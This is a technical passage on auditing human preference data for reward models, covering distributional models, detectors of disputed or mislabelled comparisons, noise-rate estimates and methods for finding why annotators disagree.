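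Agreement between models does not prove that the data are sufficient. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the disagreement among five ordinary reward models was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar text. Training on increasing amounts of data is a useful second check. If the unexplained share still falls when the auditor trains on the whole dataset instead of half, some of that share probably comes from scarce data or incomplete training.

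Fang and colleagues propose collecting more information instead. Each response gets a coarse quality label, such as bad, normal or good, which records whether its score exceeds two fixed thresholds $t_1$ and $t_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of labels above each threshold, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the standard normal curve with those shares below them, then

$$s = \frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \bar r = t_1 + s z_1$$

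Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, with 84% of labels above the lower one and 31% above the upper one. Then $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is −0.5, so the mean and standard deviation are both about 1.33. This method doesn't require a second response for comparison, and the thresholds fix the level and scale for every prompt.

In simulations with 20 random seeds, this method recovered both means and spreads better than the version trained on comparisons alone, even when some quality labels were incorrect. On HelpSteer2, the comparison-only version produced strongly correlated means and spreads, and adding quality labels weakened the correlation. But those labels came from language models and another reward model, and a fixed grade from one automatic judge contains no information about how human annotators differ. For an audit, people from the same population as the original annotators should supply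 the labels. The method also assumes normal distributions and cannot separate stable differences from momentary noise.

### Running DPL with controls

An auditor can use $r^2$ by comparing it with values from the same model, trained in the same way on data whose contents are better known. If comparisons have several labels, the auditor should keep all of them, as Zhang and colleagues did when they extended the mean-and-variance version to individual annotators' labels. The procedure is otherwise the same:

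1. **Set aside test data.** Keep some prompts out of training entirely, and calculate every $r^2$ on the same responses to those prompts. Otherwise a network that has memorized its labels can appear to explain them.
2. **Fit a baseline with one shared spread.** Train an otherwise identical model in which all responses have the same spread. If separate spreads don't improve the predicted probabilities on the test data, the labels offer little support for differences between responses.
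3. **Train on known subsets.** Fit the model separately to each instruction, collection period or annotator group that the dataset records. Also fit it to random samples of the full dataset, with the same number of labels and training passes as each subset. A lower $r^2$ in the mixed samples than in every subset suggests that mixing the subsets adds conflict.
4. **Disturb the labels deliberately.** Reverse 10%, 20% and 50% of the training labels at random. At 50%, $r^2$ on the test data should be close to 0. If it isn't, the measure is picking up something other than preferences. Reversing every label should restore the original value in the mean-and-variance version, since it only changes the sign of the means.
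5. **Repeat the runs.** Use at least five random seeds, and train on different samples of the data as well, because seeds alone do not show how much the result depends on particular comparisons. Report the range for every condition, including the controls.
6. **Change the model.** Repeat the main comparisons with the categorical version and with a stronger base model. A gap that disappears with the stronger model probably reflected text that the weaker one could not understand.

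Reversing labels also makes $r^2$ easier to interpret. Suppose a subset with one clear instruction has an $r^2$ of 0.80. Reversing 20% of its labels turns a 90% win rate into 74%, which halves the gap relative to the spread. If all gaps shrank by half, $r^2$ would fall to about 0.50. An auditor who finds an $r^2$ of 0.50 for a matched sample of the full dataset can say that mixing the instructions makes the labels about as hard to predict as reversing 20% of them.

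That comparison doesn't mean a fifth of the labels are wrong. Random reversals affect every kind of response, while two conflicting instructions may affect only refusals. The auditor should therefore calculate the average spread for each stratum on the common scale and collect retests where it is unusually wide.

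## Finding the individual comparisons affected

Once an auditor knows that hidden context affects a dataset, they need to find which comparisons it affects. Collecting several new labels for every comparison would show this directly, but would cost several times as much as the original labels. A cheaper method is to use a detector to score every comparison from existing data, then have people relabel only those with the highest scores.

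Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that a random affected comparison scores higher than a random unaffected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some researchers count a comparison as affected if people disagree about it, and others if its label is wrong. A detector can be good at finding wrong labels and useless for finding disagreement, so AUROCs based on different definitions are not interchangeable.

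| Detector | Comparisons it flags | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | The two responses have similar scores | One label per comparison |
| Distributional model with graded labels | The score distributions are wide relative to the gap between their means | Several graded labels for each training comparison |
| Rating classifier | A response is likely to get both the lowest and the highest rating | Several ratings for each training response |
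| Influence function | Training on the label worsens predictions on trusted comparisons | One label per comparison, plus a trusted set |
| Ensemble | Several reward models, on average, prefer the rejected response | One label per comparison |
| Label-confidence method | The label is improbable under the model being trained | One label per comparison; annotator identities help |

### Ordinary reward models on diverging preferences

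If annotators are divided about two responses, a reward model should ideally give them similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out comparisons from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using reward models built on Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024. One of them learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, aggregated across annotators. Its average gap between the two responses was:

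| How annotators judged the comparison | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverged | 1.22 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The gap for diverging preferences is closer to the gap for agreed ones than to the gap for ties, and it is larger when both sides have strong preferences. Language models used as judges show a similar pattern. On MultiPref, a judge with a widely used prompt picked a winner in 74% of diverging comparisons and 73% of agreed ones, compared with 43% of ties.

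Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority choice did not solve the problem. It made the Bradley-Terry model less confident everywhere. On MultiPref, the average probability the model gave to the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% for comparisons where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% for ties.

Zhang and colleagues then used a small score gap to identify comparisons with significant preferences on both sides. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49 for every ordinary reward model, including two much larger ones. Ties may partly explain these low values, since they also produce small gaps but do not count as diverging.

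Most of these values are indistinguishable from guessing. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref comparisons are affected, as in the full dataset, the 95% interval from sampling error alone is about ±0.08. The exception is the lowest value, 0.400, from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Reversing its score to flag the largest gaps would give an AUROC of 0.600 on the same data, but an auditor would need to test this on fresh data before relying on it.

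### Detectors that use graded labels

The original DPL loss uses only the winner of each comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with it and reached an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. The model predicted only 53% and 57% of annotators' preferences, compared with 64% to 68% for the ordinary models. Siththaranjan and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy with their own version, so Zhang and colleagues' model may have been a poor fit.

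Zhang and colleagues' alternative keeps DPL's normal distributions but also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. It divides the difference between two scores into fixed ranges. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training matches the predicted share of each answer to the share of annotators who gave it. Graded answers can distinguish a near-tie from a serious disagreement even when the average difference is the same. With an average difference of 0.5, for example, the predicted answers are:

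| Standard deviation of the difference | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |

During training, the model also allows for correlation between the two scores, because annotators tend to give similar responses similar scores. It estimates this correlation from the share of annotators who called the comparison a tie. The detector's score is

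$$|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each response's scores, and the researchers chose $\lambda$ using 500 separate comparisons. A low value indicates likely disagreement. The AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with the same accuracy as an ordinary reward model.

For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict how annotators would distribute their ratings of a response from 1 to 5. To measure how divisive a response is, they multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. The product is 0.09 if both probabilities are 30%, but 0.012 if they are 2% and 60%. This classifier had the highest AUROC, 0.648, but its score misses some disagreements. For example, a response that half of the annotators rate 2 and the other half rate 4 scores zero.

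With 500 test comparisons, the classifier is clearly better than guessing, but the difference between 0.573 and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 is too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement from 0.549 to 0.615 on MultiPref is suggestive. These detectors need several labels per comparison only for training, so an auditor can collect those labels for part of a dataset, train a detector on that part and use it to score the rest.

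### Searching a benchmark for divisive prompts

A detector can also look for prompts that divide people regardless of the response. Zhang and colleagues applied their rating classifier to WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' prompts. For each prompt, they scored the responses of the five highest-ranked models and averaged the scores. They then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages.

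In 21 of the 50 cases, some models complied with the request and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. In 8 cases, the prompt was underspecified. In 6 of those, one model asked the user for clarification, and it lost 5 times. A model could therefore lose points for a cautious policy that many people would support.

The search found problems in the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much the ranking helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not read a random sample of 50 prompts for comparison. The share of problematic prompts in WildBench as a whole is therefore also unknown.

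### Influence functions

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used a set of trusted comparisons, called the validation set, to find suspicious labels. An influence function estimates how the reward model's loss on the validation set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d)$$

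Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the loss on training comparison $d$, which shows how that loss changes with each model parameter, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The term $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell(d)$ estimates how the parameters would change if $d$ had more weight in training. Multiplying it by the gradient of the validation loss, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, estimates how much that change would raise or lower the loss on the trusted comparisons in the validation set. The detector flags $d$ if the result is positive, which means that giving $d$ more weight would be expected to raise the validation loss.

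Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical for a language model. Min and colleagues used an approximation and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Processing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, and calculating all the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

The researchers introduced two biases into samples of 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For length, they reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. For flattery, two language models rated how sycophantic each response was, and the researchers reversed 4.17% of the labels in favour of the more sycophantic response. The shorter response won in the validation set for length, and the less sycophantic response won in the validation set for flattery.

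| | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted comparisons | 2,629 | 171 |
| AUROC of influence scores | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Best AUROC among four statistical baselines | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Average precision (guessing would give the share reversed) | 0.237 | 0.121 |
| Other labels flagged when the detector catches 80% of reversed ones | 34% | 51% |

At these AUROCs, an auditor would have to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 comparisons to catch 80% of the length reversals, and only 14% of the flagged labels would be reversals (last row). For flattery, only 6% of the flagged labels would be reversals.

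For the length test, Min and colleagues did not report results for a simple rule that flags every comparison won by the longer response. This rule would catch all the planted reversals. In the original validation data, the longer response won 57% of the time. If the same was true of the training data, the rule would have an AUROC of about 0.69, which is better than all four baselines. Influence scores still do better, but by a smaller margin than over the baselines in the table.

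#### The validation set decides what counts as wrong

When Min and colleagues replaced the trusted comparisons with ones in which the longer response had won, the AUROC for length fell from 0.800 to 0.202, because the detector now ranked the reversed labels as the most helpful. The trusted comparisons should also resemble the training data, since using ones from HelpSteer2 gave an AUROC of only 0.620. A small number is enough, as performance levelled off at about 50 comparisons for length and 100 for flattery.

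Because of this dependence, if hidden context leads two groups of annotators to legitimately prefer different responses, a validation set from one group will make the other group's labels look harmful. An auditor could instead build a validation set from each group and calculate two influence scores for every comparison. Comparisons that improve predictions for one group and worsen them for the other are likely points of conflict. Min and colleagues did not test this use, so an auditor should first try it on a conflict planted in the data.

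#### The check on original labels

Min and colleagues also applied the method to unaltered HH-RLHF data. Four people, two of them authors, judged the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence scores and 100 random ones. They did not know the original labels and could declare a tie.

| | Chose the other response | Agreed with the label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
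| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flagged for flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The table shows only that a new annotator disagreed with the old one. Min and colleagues call the first column mislabeled, which is often fair, since the preferred response in several published examples contains plain factual errors. But the two annotators may also have disagreed because they wanted different things.

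The evidence for correcting the flagged labels automatically is much weaker. Reversing them raised the reward model's accuracy on comparisons won by the shorter response but lowered it on those won by the longer one. The reward model trained on the original labels was right on only 49% of the two sets combined. This is worse than guessing, which makes the other accuracies hard to interpret.

### Ensembles of reward models

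A developer without trusted comparisons can look for labels that contradict the rest of the dataset. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this idea in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. For every comparison, they calculated the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's under each model, then took the mean and standard deviation of the ten differences. The mean was below zero for about 25% of the training data, so in those comparisons the models on average scored the rejected response higher.

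Wang and colleagues checked the ranking against labels from GPT-4, then a leading model. GPT-4's label matched the original for 16% of the 500 validation comparisons with the lowest means, 54% of those with means near zero and 96% of those with the highest. The ranking therefore predicts where GPT-4's labels will differ from the originals, but this doesn't prove that the low-ranked labels are wrong, because GPT-4 and the reward models may both reflect the majority's taste.

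In the Pell Grant example, every label from a low-income student would have a mean of about −1.39 across the ten models, the gap that the 80–20 split produces. The standard deviation would not reveal the problem, because all ten models agree. Wang and colleagues found that reversing the labels with the lowest means improved accuracy on their validation set, but doing so here would replace the low-income students' preferences with the majority's and make the 80–20 split unanimous.

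### Label-confidence methods

Newer methods get a similar signal from one or two training runs instead of ten. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, recorded each comparison's loss on every pass through the data. They called a comparison robust if its average loss was low, non-robust if its loss was high and the model usually predicted the opposite preference, and ambiguous if its loss varied a lot and the model's predictions were close to random.

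Selecting data this way is circular, because the model used to filter the labels was trained on them. If it has learned a mistake, it will keep the comparisons that repeat the mistake and discard the ones that could correct it. *Two Minds Better Than One* reduces this problem by training two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the comparisons on which it has the lowest loss, and the other model trains on that selection.

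When 40% of HH-RLHF's training labels were reversed at random, the method reached 74.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, compared with 67.6% for a single model that selected its own data and 64.4% for ordinary training. These figures measure the final reward model, not how many of the discarded labels were wrong. The method's two models also learn from the same pool of annotators. Exchanging selections can cancel one model's accidental mistakes, but it can't protect a minority preference that both models treat as noise.

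#### Reliability scores for annotators

If a dataset records who gave each label, a method can also estimate how reliable each annotator is. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, calculate the probability that a label is correct as

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability for the annotator's choice and $\eta$ is the annotator's estimated reliability. If $p$ is 0.2, a label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 has a 69% chance of being correct, and one from an annotator with a reliability of 0.6 has a 27% chance. Each annotator's new reliability is the average $w$ of their labels, and the calculation repeats as the model trains.

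Cao and colleagues proved that this process recovers true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already correct. In tests with artificial errors, the estimates closely followed the true values. On MultiPref, most annotators had high reliability scores and a minority had low ones. Training with these weights raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 39.3% to 44.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automatic judge.

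The method assumes that every comparison has one correct answer. Suppose a low-income student judges only comparisons like the Pell Grant one and always chooses the grant response, which the model gives a probability of 0.2. The student's reliability score $w$ falls from 0.9 to 0.69, then 0.36, then 0.12. Once $w$ is below 0.5, training mostly pushes the model toward the response the student rejected. A low score is therefore a reason to retest an annotator before treating their labels as careless.

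#### Weights for correct, reversed and tied labels

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds the possibility of a tie. During direct preference optimization, it measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It standardizes this margin using recent batches, then divides a total weight of 1 among three explanations. A high margin gives more weight to a correct label, a very low one to a reversed label, and one near the recent average to a tie.

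How well the weights detect planted reversals depends on where those reversals are:

| Planted reversals | AUROC of the "reversed" weight |
|---|---|
| 20% of labels, at random | 0.731 |
| 5%, on hard comparisons | 0.293 |
| 10%, on hard comparisons | 0.368 |
| 20%, on hard comparisons | 0.493 |
| 30%, on hard comparisons | 0.592 |

With 5% of labels reversed on hard comparisons, the reversed labels had an average "reversed" weight of only 0.07, while the other labels averaged 0.28. Cho and colleagues note that the other labels may include natural errors, which would lower the AUROC. Even so, a good result on random reversals is weak evidence of good performance on hard comparisons, where real annotators are more likely to make mistakes.

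The tie weight is a weak detector too. When Cho and colleagues added comparisons whose responses had exactly equal quality scores, the tie weight found them with an AUROC of 0.619, while the "reversed" weight reached 0.659. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for unanimous comparisons, 0.090 for divided ones and 0.100 when most annotators chose a tie. With more than 10,000 comparisons, these differences are statistically significant but too small to sort individual comparisons. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the labels. The weights are meant to improve training, which a method can do without identifying errors accurately.

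### Why published noise rates are not counts of errors

Papers on noisy preferences often give a percentage of bad labels. Both *RE-PO* and *Two Minds Better Than One* cite a range of 20% to 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists much more varied estimates, including 39.0% for HH-RLHF, 47.8% for SHP, 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

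These figures from Pan and colleagues are the percentages of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a tool that looks for label errors by finding labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong. A weaker classifier or a different threshold would give a different percentage for the same dataset.

The figures are also hard to compare across datasets because the labels mean different things. Pan and colleagues work with one response at a time, which suits HelpSteer because it rates each response. An HH-RLHF label only records which of two responses was preferred, so a good response is marked as rejected whenever the other is better.

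That difference alone could produce a high noise rate. Suppose every label is correct and each comparison pairs two random responses to the same prompt. A response better than 60% of the alternatives wins 60% of the time. A perfect judge of quality who saw only that response would predict a win and be wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all responses, the judge's predictions would contradict 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct. The noise rates therefore don't show that HH-RLHF has about ten times as many errors as HelpSteer.

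Estimates for HH-RLHF alone vary widely with the method:

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| New annotators chose the other response, random sample of 100 (length study) | 13% |
| The average of ten reward models favoured the rejected response | about 25% |
| New annotators chose the other response, random sample of 100 (flattery study) | 33% |
| Cleanlab flagged the sample | 39% |

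The two random samples come from different parts of the dataset, which may explain some of the difference between 13% and 33%. *Two Minds Better Than One* suggests estimating the noise rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data. This gives an actual count, but only of disagreements with the new judge.

Pan and colleagues set the share of data their method leaves out equal to the estimated noise rate. Applying the same rule to HH-RLHF would discard 39% of it.

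### What a flag is worth

An auditor deciding whether to use a detector needs to know how many flagged comparisons will turn out to be affected. Take a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, of which 11% are affected, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.615, as for MultiPref. Assume that scores follow normal distributions with the same variance for affected and unaffected comparisons. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

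$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.615) \approx 0.41$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The two distributions overlap almost completely. To flag the top tenth, the auditor sets the threshold 1.34 standard deviations above the unaffected average. About 17.8% of affected comparisons and 9.0% of unaffected ones score above it, which gives 195 true hits and 805 false alarms.

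| AUROC | Share affected | True hits among the top tenth | Affected comparisons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.615 | 11% | 19.5% | 18% |
| 0.648 | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 41% | 38% |

The scores are not exactly normally distributed, but assuming they are works well for the influence detectors. Under that assumption, catching 80% of reversed labels would also flag 36% of the other labels for length and 52% for flattery. The actual figures were 34% and 51%.

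Whether 19.5% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged comparisons. If people relabel them, the detector is useful, because about one in five comparisons they read will be affected, instead of one in nine. If the developer deletes them, the dataset loses 805 sound comparisons along with the 195 affected ones, and 905 affected ones remain.

A weak detector can still help locate an affected category. If 30% of refusals are affected, compared with 11% elsewhere, the average score for refusals will be about 0.08 standard deviations higher. An auditor needs roughly 650 refusals to distinguish that difference from chance. The auditor should also relabel some of them, in case the detector gives all refusals high scores whether or not people disagree about them.

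### Validating a detector

Published AUROCs come from particular datasets and models, so an auditor should test a detector on the dataset being audited. The easiest way is to change a small share of the labels according to a rule, train the detector without marking which ones changed, and check how highly it ranks them.

The planted problem should resemble the suspected one. Randomly reversing labels imitates careless clicks. To imitate hidden context, the auditor can relabel half of the comparisons by a second criterion, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did with helpfulness and harmlessness, and check whether the detector finds the comparisons on which the two criteria conflict. A trivial rule, such as flagging every comparison won by the longer response, is also worth testing, because a detector that can't beat it doesn't justify the extra computation.

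A planted problem is artificial, so the auditor should also test the detector on held-out comparisons with several labels each, from prompts outside the training data. Calculating one AUROC against unanimous comparisons and another against ties helps, because a detector that confuses ties with disagreement will do well on the first and badly on the second. With 11% of comparisons affected, about 2,000 held-out comparisons are enough to estimate an AUROC to within 0.04.

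Even a perfect detector would not reach 1 on this test, because a few labels give only a rough estimate of how divided opinion is. Four annotators will all agree 12.5% of the time when opinion is evenly split, and will include at least one dissenter 34% of the time when it is split 90–10.

Finally, people should relabel a sample of flagged comparisons mixed with random ones, without knowing which are which. These annotators should come from the same population as the original ones and follow the same instructions, but be allowed to choose a tie. They should not see the original labels, and the responses should appear in random order. In Min and colleagues' check, 100 comparisons of each kind were enough to distinguish 47% from 13%. Distinguishing 19.5% from 11% takes about 280 of each.

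Several new labels per comparison are much more informative than one. If five new annotators split three to two, the original label probably reflects a real difference of opinion, and replacing it with the majority choice would hide that. If all five choose the response the original annotator rejected, a mistake is more likely but not certain. When opinion is split 80–20, five annotators will all side with the majority about a third of the time, and the original annotator may have held the minority view.

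## Finding out what the hidden context is

A detector can help an auditor find the comparisons that are likely to divide annotators, but it doesn't show why they disagree. The developer needs to know the cause, because collecting shorter responses won't fix an instruction that people read in two ways. The simplest way to look for a cause is to read the comparisons that divide annotators.

### Reading a sample

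Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging preferences from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and from these they developed a scheme of ten causes in four classes:

| Class | Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
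| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Mostly creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Declining because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Declining because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
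| Refusals | Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | Whether there is an error, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

The causes overlap. The percentages add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, so the average comparison has about 1.6 causes. For example, a long response is often also a list, and two refusals on safety grounds can count in two rows. MultiPref probably has more disputes about refusals because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

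To test the scheme, three of the researchers applied it to 50 new comparisons from each dataset. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Only MultiPref's alpha is above 0.667, the usual minimum for content analysis. Readers who had not helped to write the scheme would probably agree with each other less.

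All but one of the percentages in the table are even numbers, which suggests that they come from those 50 comparisons. If so, the 95% interval for verbosity in MultiPref runs from about 26% to 52%, and the difference between the two error rates could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not from annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text and coded only comparisons with diverging preferences, so their analysis shows only that the responses differed in ways people might have tastes about. Responses also differ in length when everyone agrees on the winner. An auditor should therefore mix in comparisons without disagreement and code them all without knowing which are which. If, for example, length differs noticeably in 38% of the divided comparisons and 35% of the others, it explains very little of the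 disagreement.

Some causes of inconsistency are in the instructions or the interface, so an auditor should check those as well as the responses. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparison of ratings and choices, a student's ratings implied the same preference as the student's own choice only 60% of the time. The researchers had deliberately left "quality" undefined, so students could have judged single responses by one idea of quality and pairs by another.

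### Learning features from pairs of responses

Reading is slow, and readers tend to find the causes they have in mind. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe an automated alternative that does not need a list of causes in advance:

1. **Take the difference.** Convert both responses to embeddings and subtract one from the other, which gives a numerical summary of how they differ.
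2. **Find a few features.** Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each difference from a handful of features. The researchers used 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active in a typical comparison. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it and negative if B does.
3. **Name them.** Show a language model five comparisons with large values of a feature and ask what distinguishes the responses. Then have a model apply that description to 300 other comparisons, and keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature.
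4. **Relate them to the labels.** Fit a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(c + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $c$ is a constant. A positive $\beta_j$ means that annotators tended to choose responses with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

The first three steps use no preference labels, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying to label it. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset. Both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses from 21 models, and those responses differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model for four responses with diverse values,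 so its responses differ more in content. Annotators can't express a preference for traditional over secular values if the responses they compare never differ in that respect.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Averaged over five of them, the features predicted preference labels with an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. On HH-RLHF, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the features achieved only 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the method provides little information about disagreements over correctness.

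### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The seven datasets were HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture, votes on Reddit comments, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Some of the estimated effects were large:

| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
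| Arena | Refuses a request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Flippant jokes also raised a response's chance of winning in Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A developer who combines these datasets without recording which dataset each label came from creates new hidden context, even if each dataset is consistent on its own.

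When a response lost on Arena for refusing, the winning response often had toxic or sexual content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 comparisons with the largest values of this feature and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores did not change significantly. The same reversals changed the Arena ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points.

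This experiment is good evidence that a small, identifiable set of labels made the reward model less safe, but it doesn't show that the voters misjudged what they wanted. Reversing their labels replaces their preference with the developer's safety policy. That may be right, but the developer should record it as a policy decision, not an error correction.

### When a readable name misleads

Movva and colleagues think Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured responses that mentioned sustainability because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. For example, one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability in conversations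 where it matters.

A feature's description can also fit it poorly. Across all 32 features, the average correlation between a feature and its description was 0.33, and about 20 descriptions per dataset passed the significance test. With 300 comparisons and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading comparisons with a range of feature values.

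They also checked the features against reasons that Community Alignment's annotators had written. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. A language model judged matches by subject alone, regardless of whether the annotator liked or disliked it. The result therefore suggests that the features concern things annotators notice, but it doesn't show that those things determined their choices.

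### Extracting written principles

In constitutional AI, a developer writes principles and a language model uses them to judge responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) reverses this process by searching for the principles that best reproduce existing labels. A language model reads each labelled comparison and proposes reasons for the choice, such as a preference for the more polite response. The method groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the dataset, and the method keeps those that match the labels more often than they contradict them and apply to at least 10% of comparisons.

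To check the result, a language model labels new comparisons with only the principles as a guide. This check needs a baseline, because a model whose preferences already match the annotators' will agree with them whatever the principles are. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every label in a dataset. A model without principles agreed with 27% of the reversed labels, and a model given principles extracted from 65 comparisons agreed with 66%.

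Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their method with the top ten principles from inverse constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of the 50 from each method, 43 features and 28 principles significantly predicted the labels. The principles missed the preference against refusals in Arena and tended to be more general, such as one favoring direct and specific answers. When they put both sets into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so an auditor may learn something from running both methods.

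Neither method shows that annotators used the reasons it finds. Findeis and colleagues warn that several sets of principles may explain the same labels equally well.

### Effects that cancel when groups are pooled

Both methods can also miss a feature that matters a great deal to everyone. Suppose two groups of annotators each give 200 labels on comparisons in which one response is clearly longer:

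| | Chose the longer response | Coefficient for "longer" |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | +0.85 |
| Group 2 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Pooled | 50% | 0 |

A regression on the pooled labels shows no effect of length. Controlling for length, as Movva and colleagues do, would not solve this problem, because their regression gives length the same weight for everyone.

If the dataset records the groups, the auditor can fit a second regression with a separate coefficient for each group, then use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the extra coefficient improves the fit by more than chance would. The test statistic here is about 66, and anything above 3.8 is significant at the 5% level.

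Findeis and colleagues found a possible real case of hidden context in PRISM. Principles extracted for participants born in one region favoured concise responses, while those for another region often favoured more detail. But the researchers used only 30 comparisons for one group and 80 for the other, and chose them because they fitted each group's known opinion of a particular model. They also tested the principles on the same comparisons, so the contrast is still a hypothesis to test on other data.

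#### When only annotator identities are available

When a dataset doesn't record groups, an auditor can still estimate separate feature weights for each annotator. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment, which has 3,603 annotators in five countries, with a median of 26 conversations each. Its developers told annotators to follow their own opinion instead of an external standard. Movva and colleagues modeled the annotators' weights for feature $j$ as normally distributed with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\omega_j$.

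Annotators differed most over prose versus bulleted lists, with a mean of −0.37 for prose and a standard deviation of 0.42. The share of annotators who prefer prose is the part of this distribution above zero:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-0.37}{0.42}\right) \approx 0.19$$

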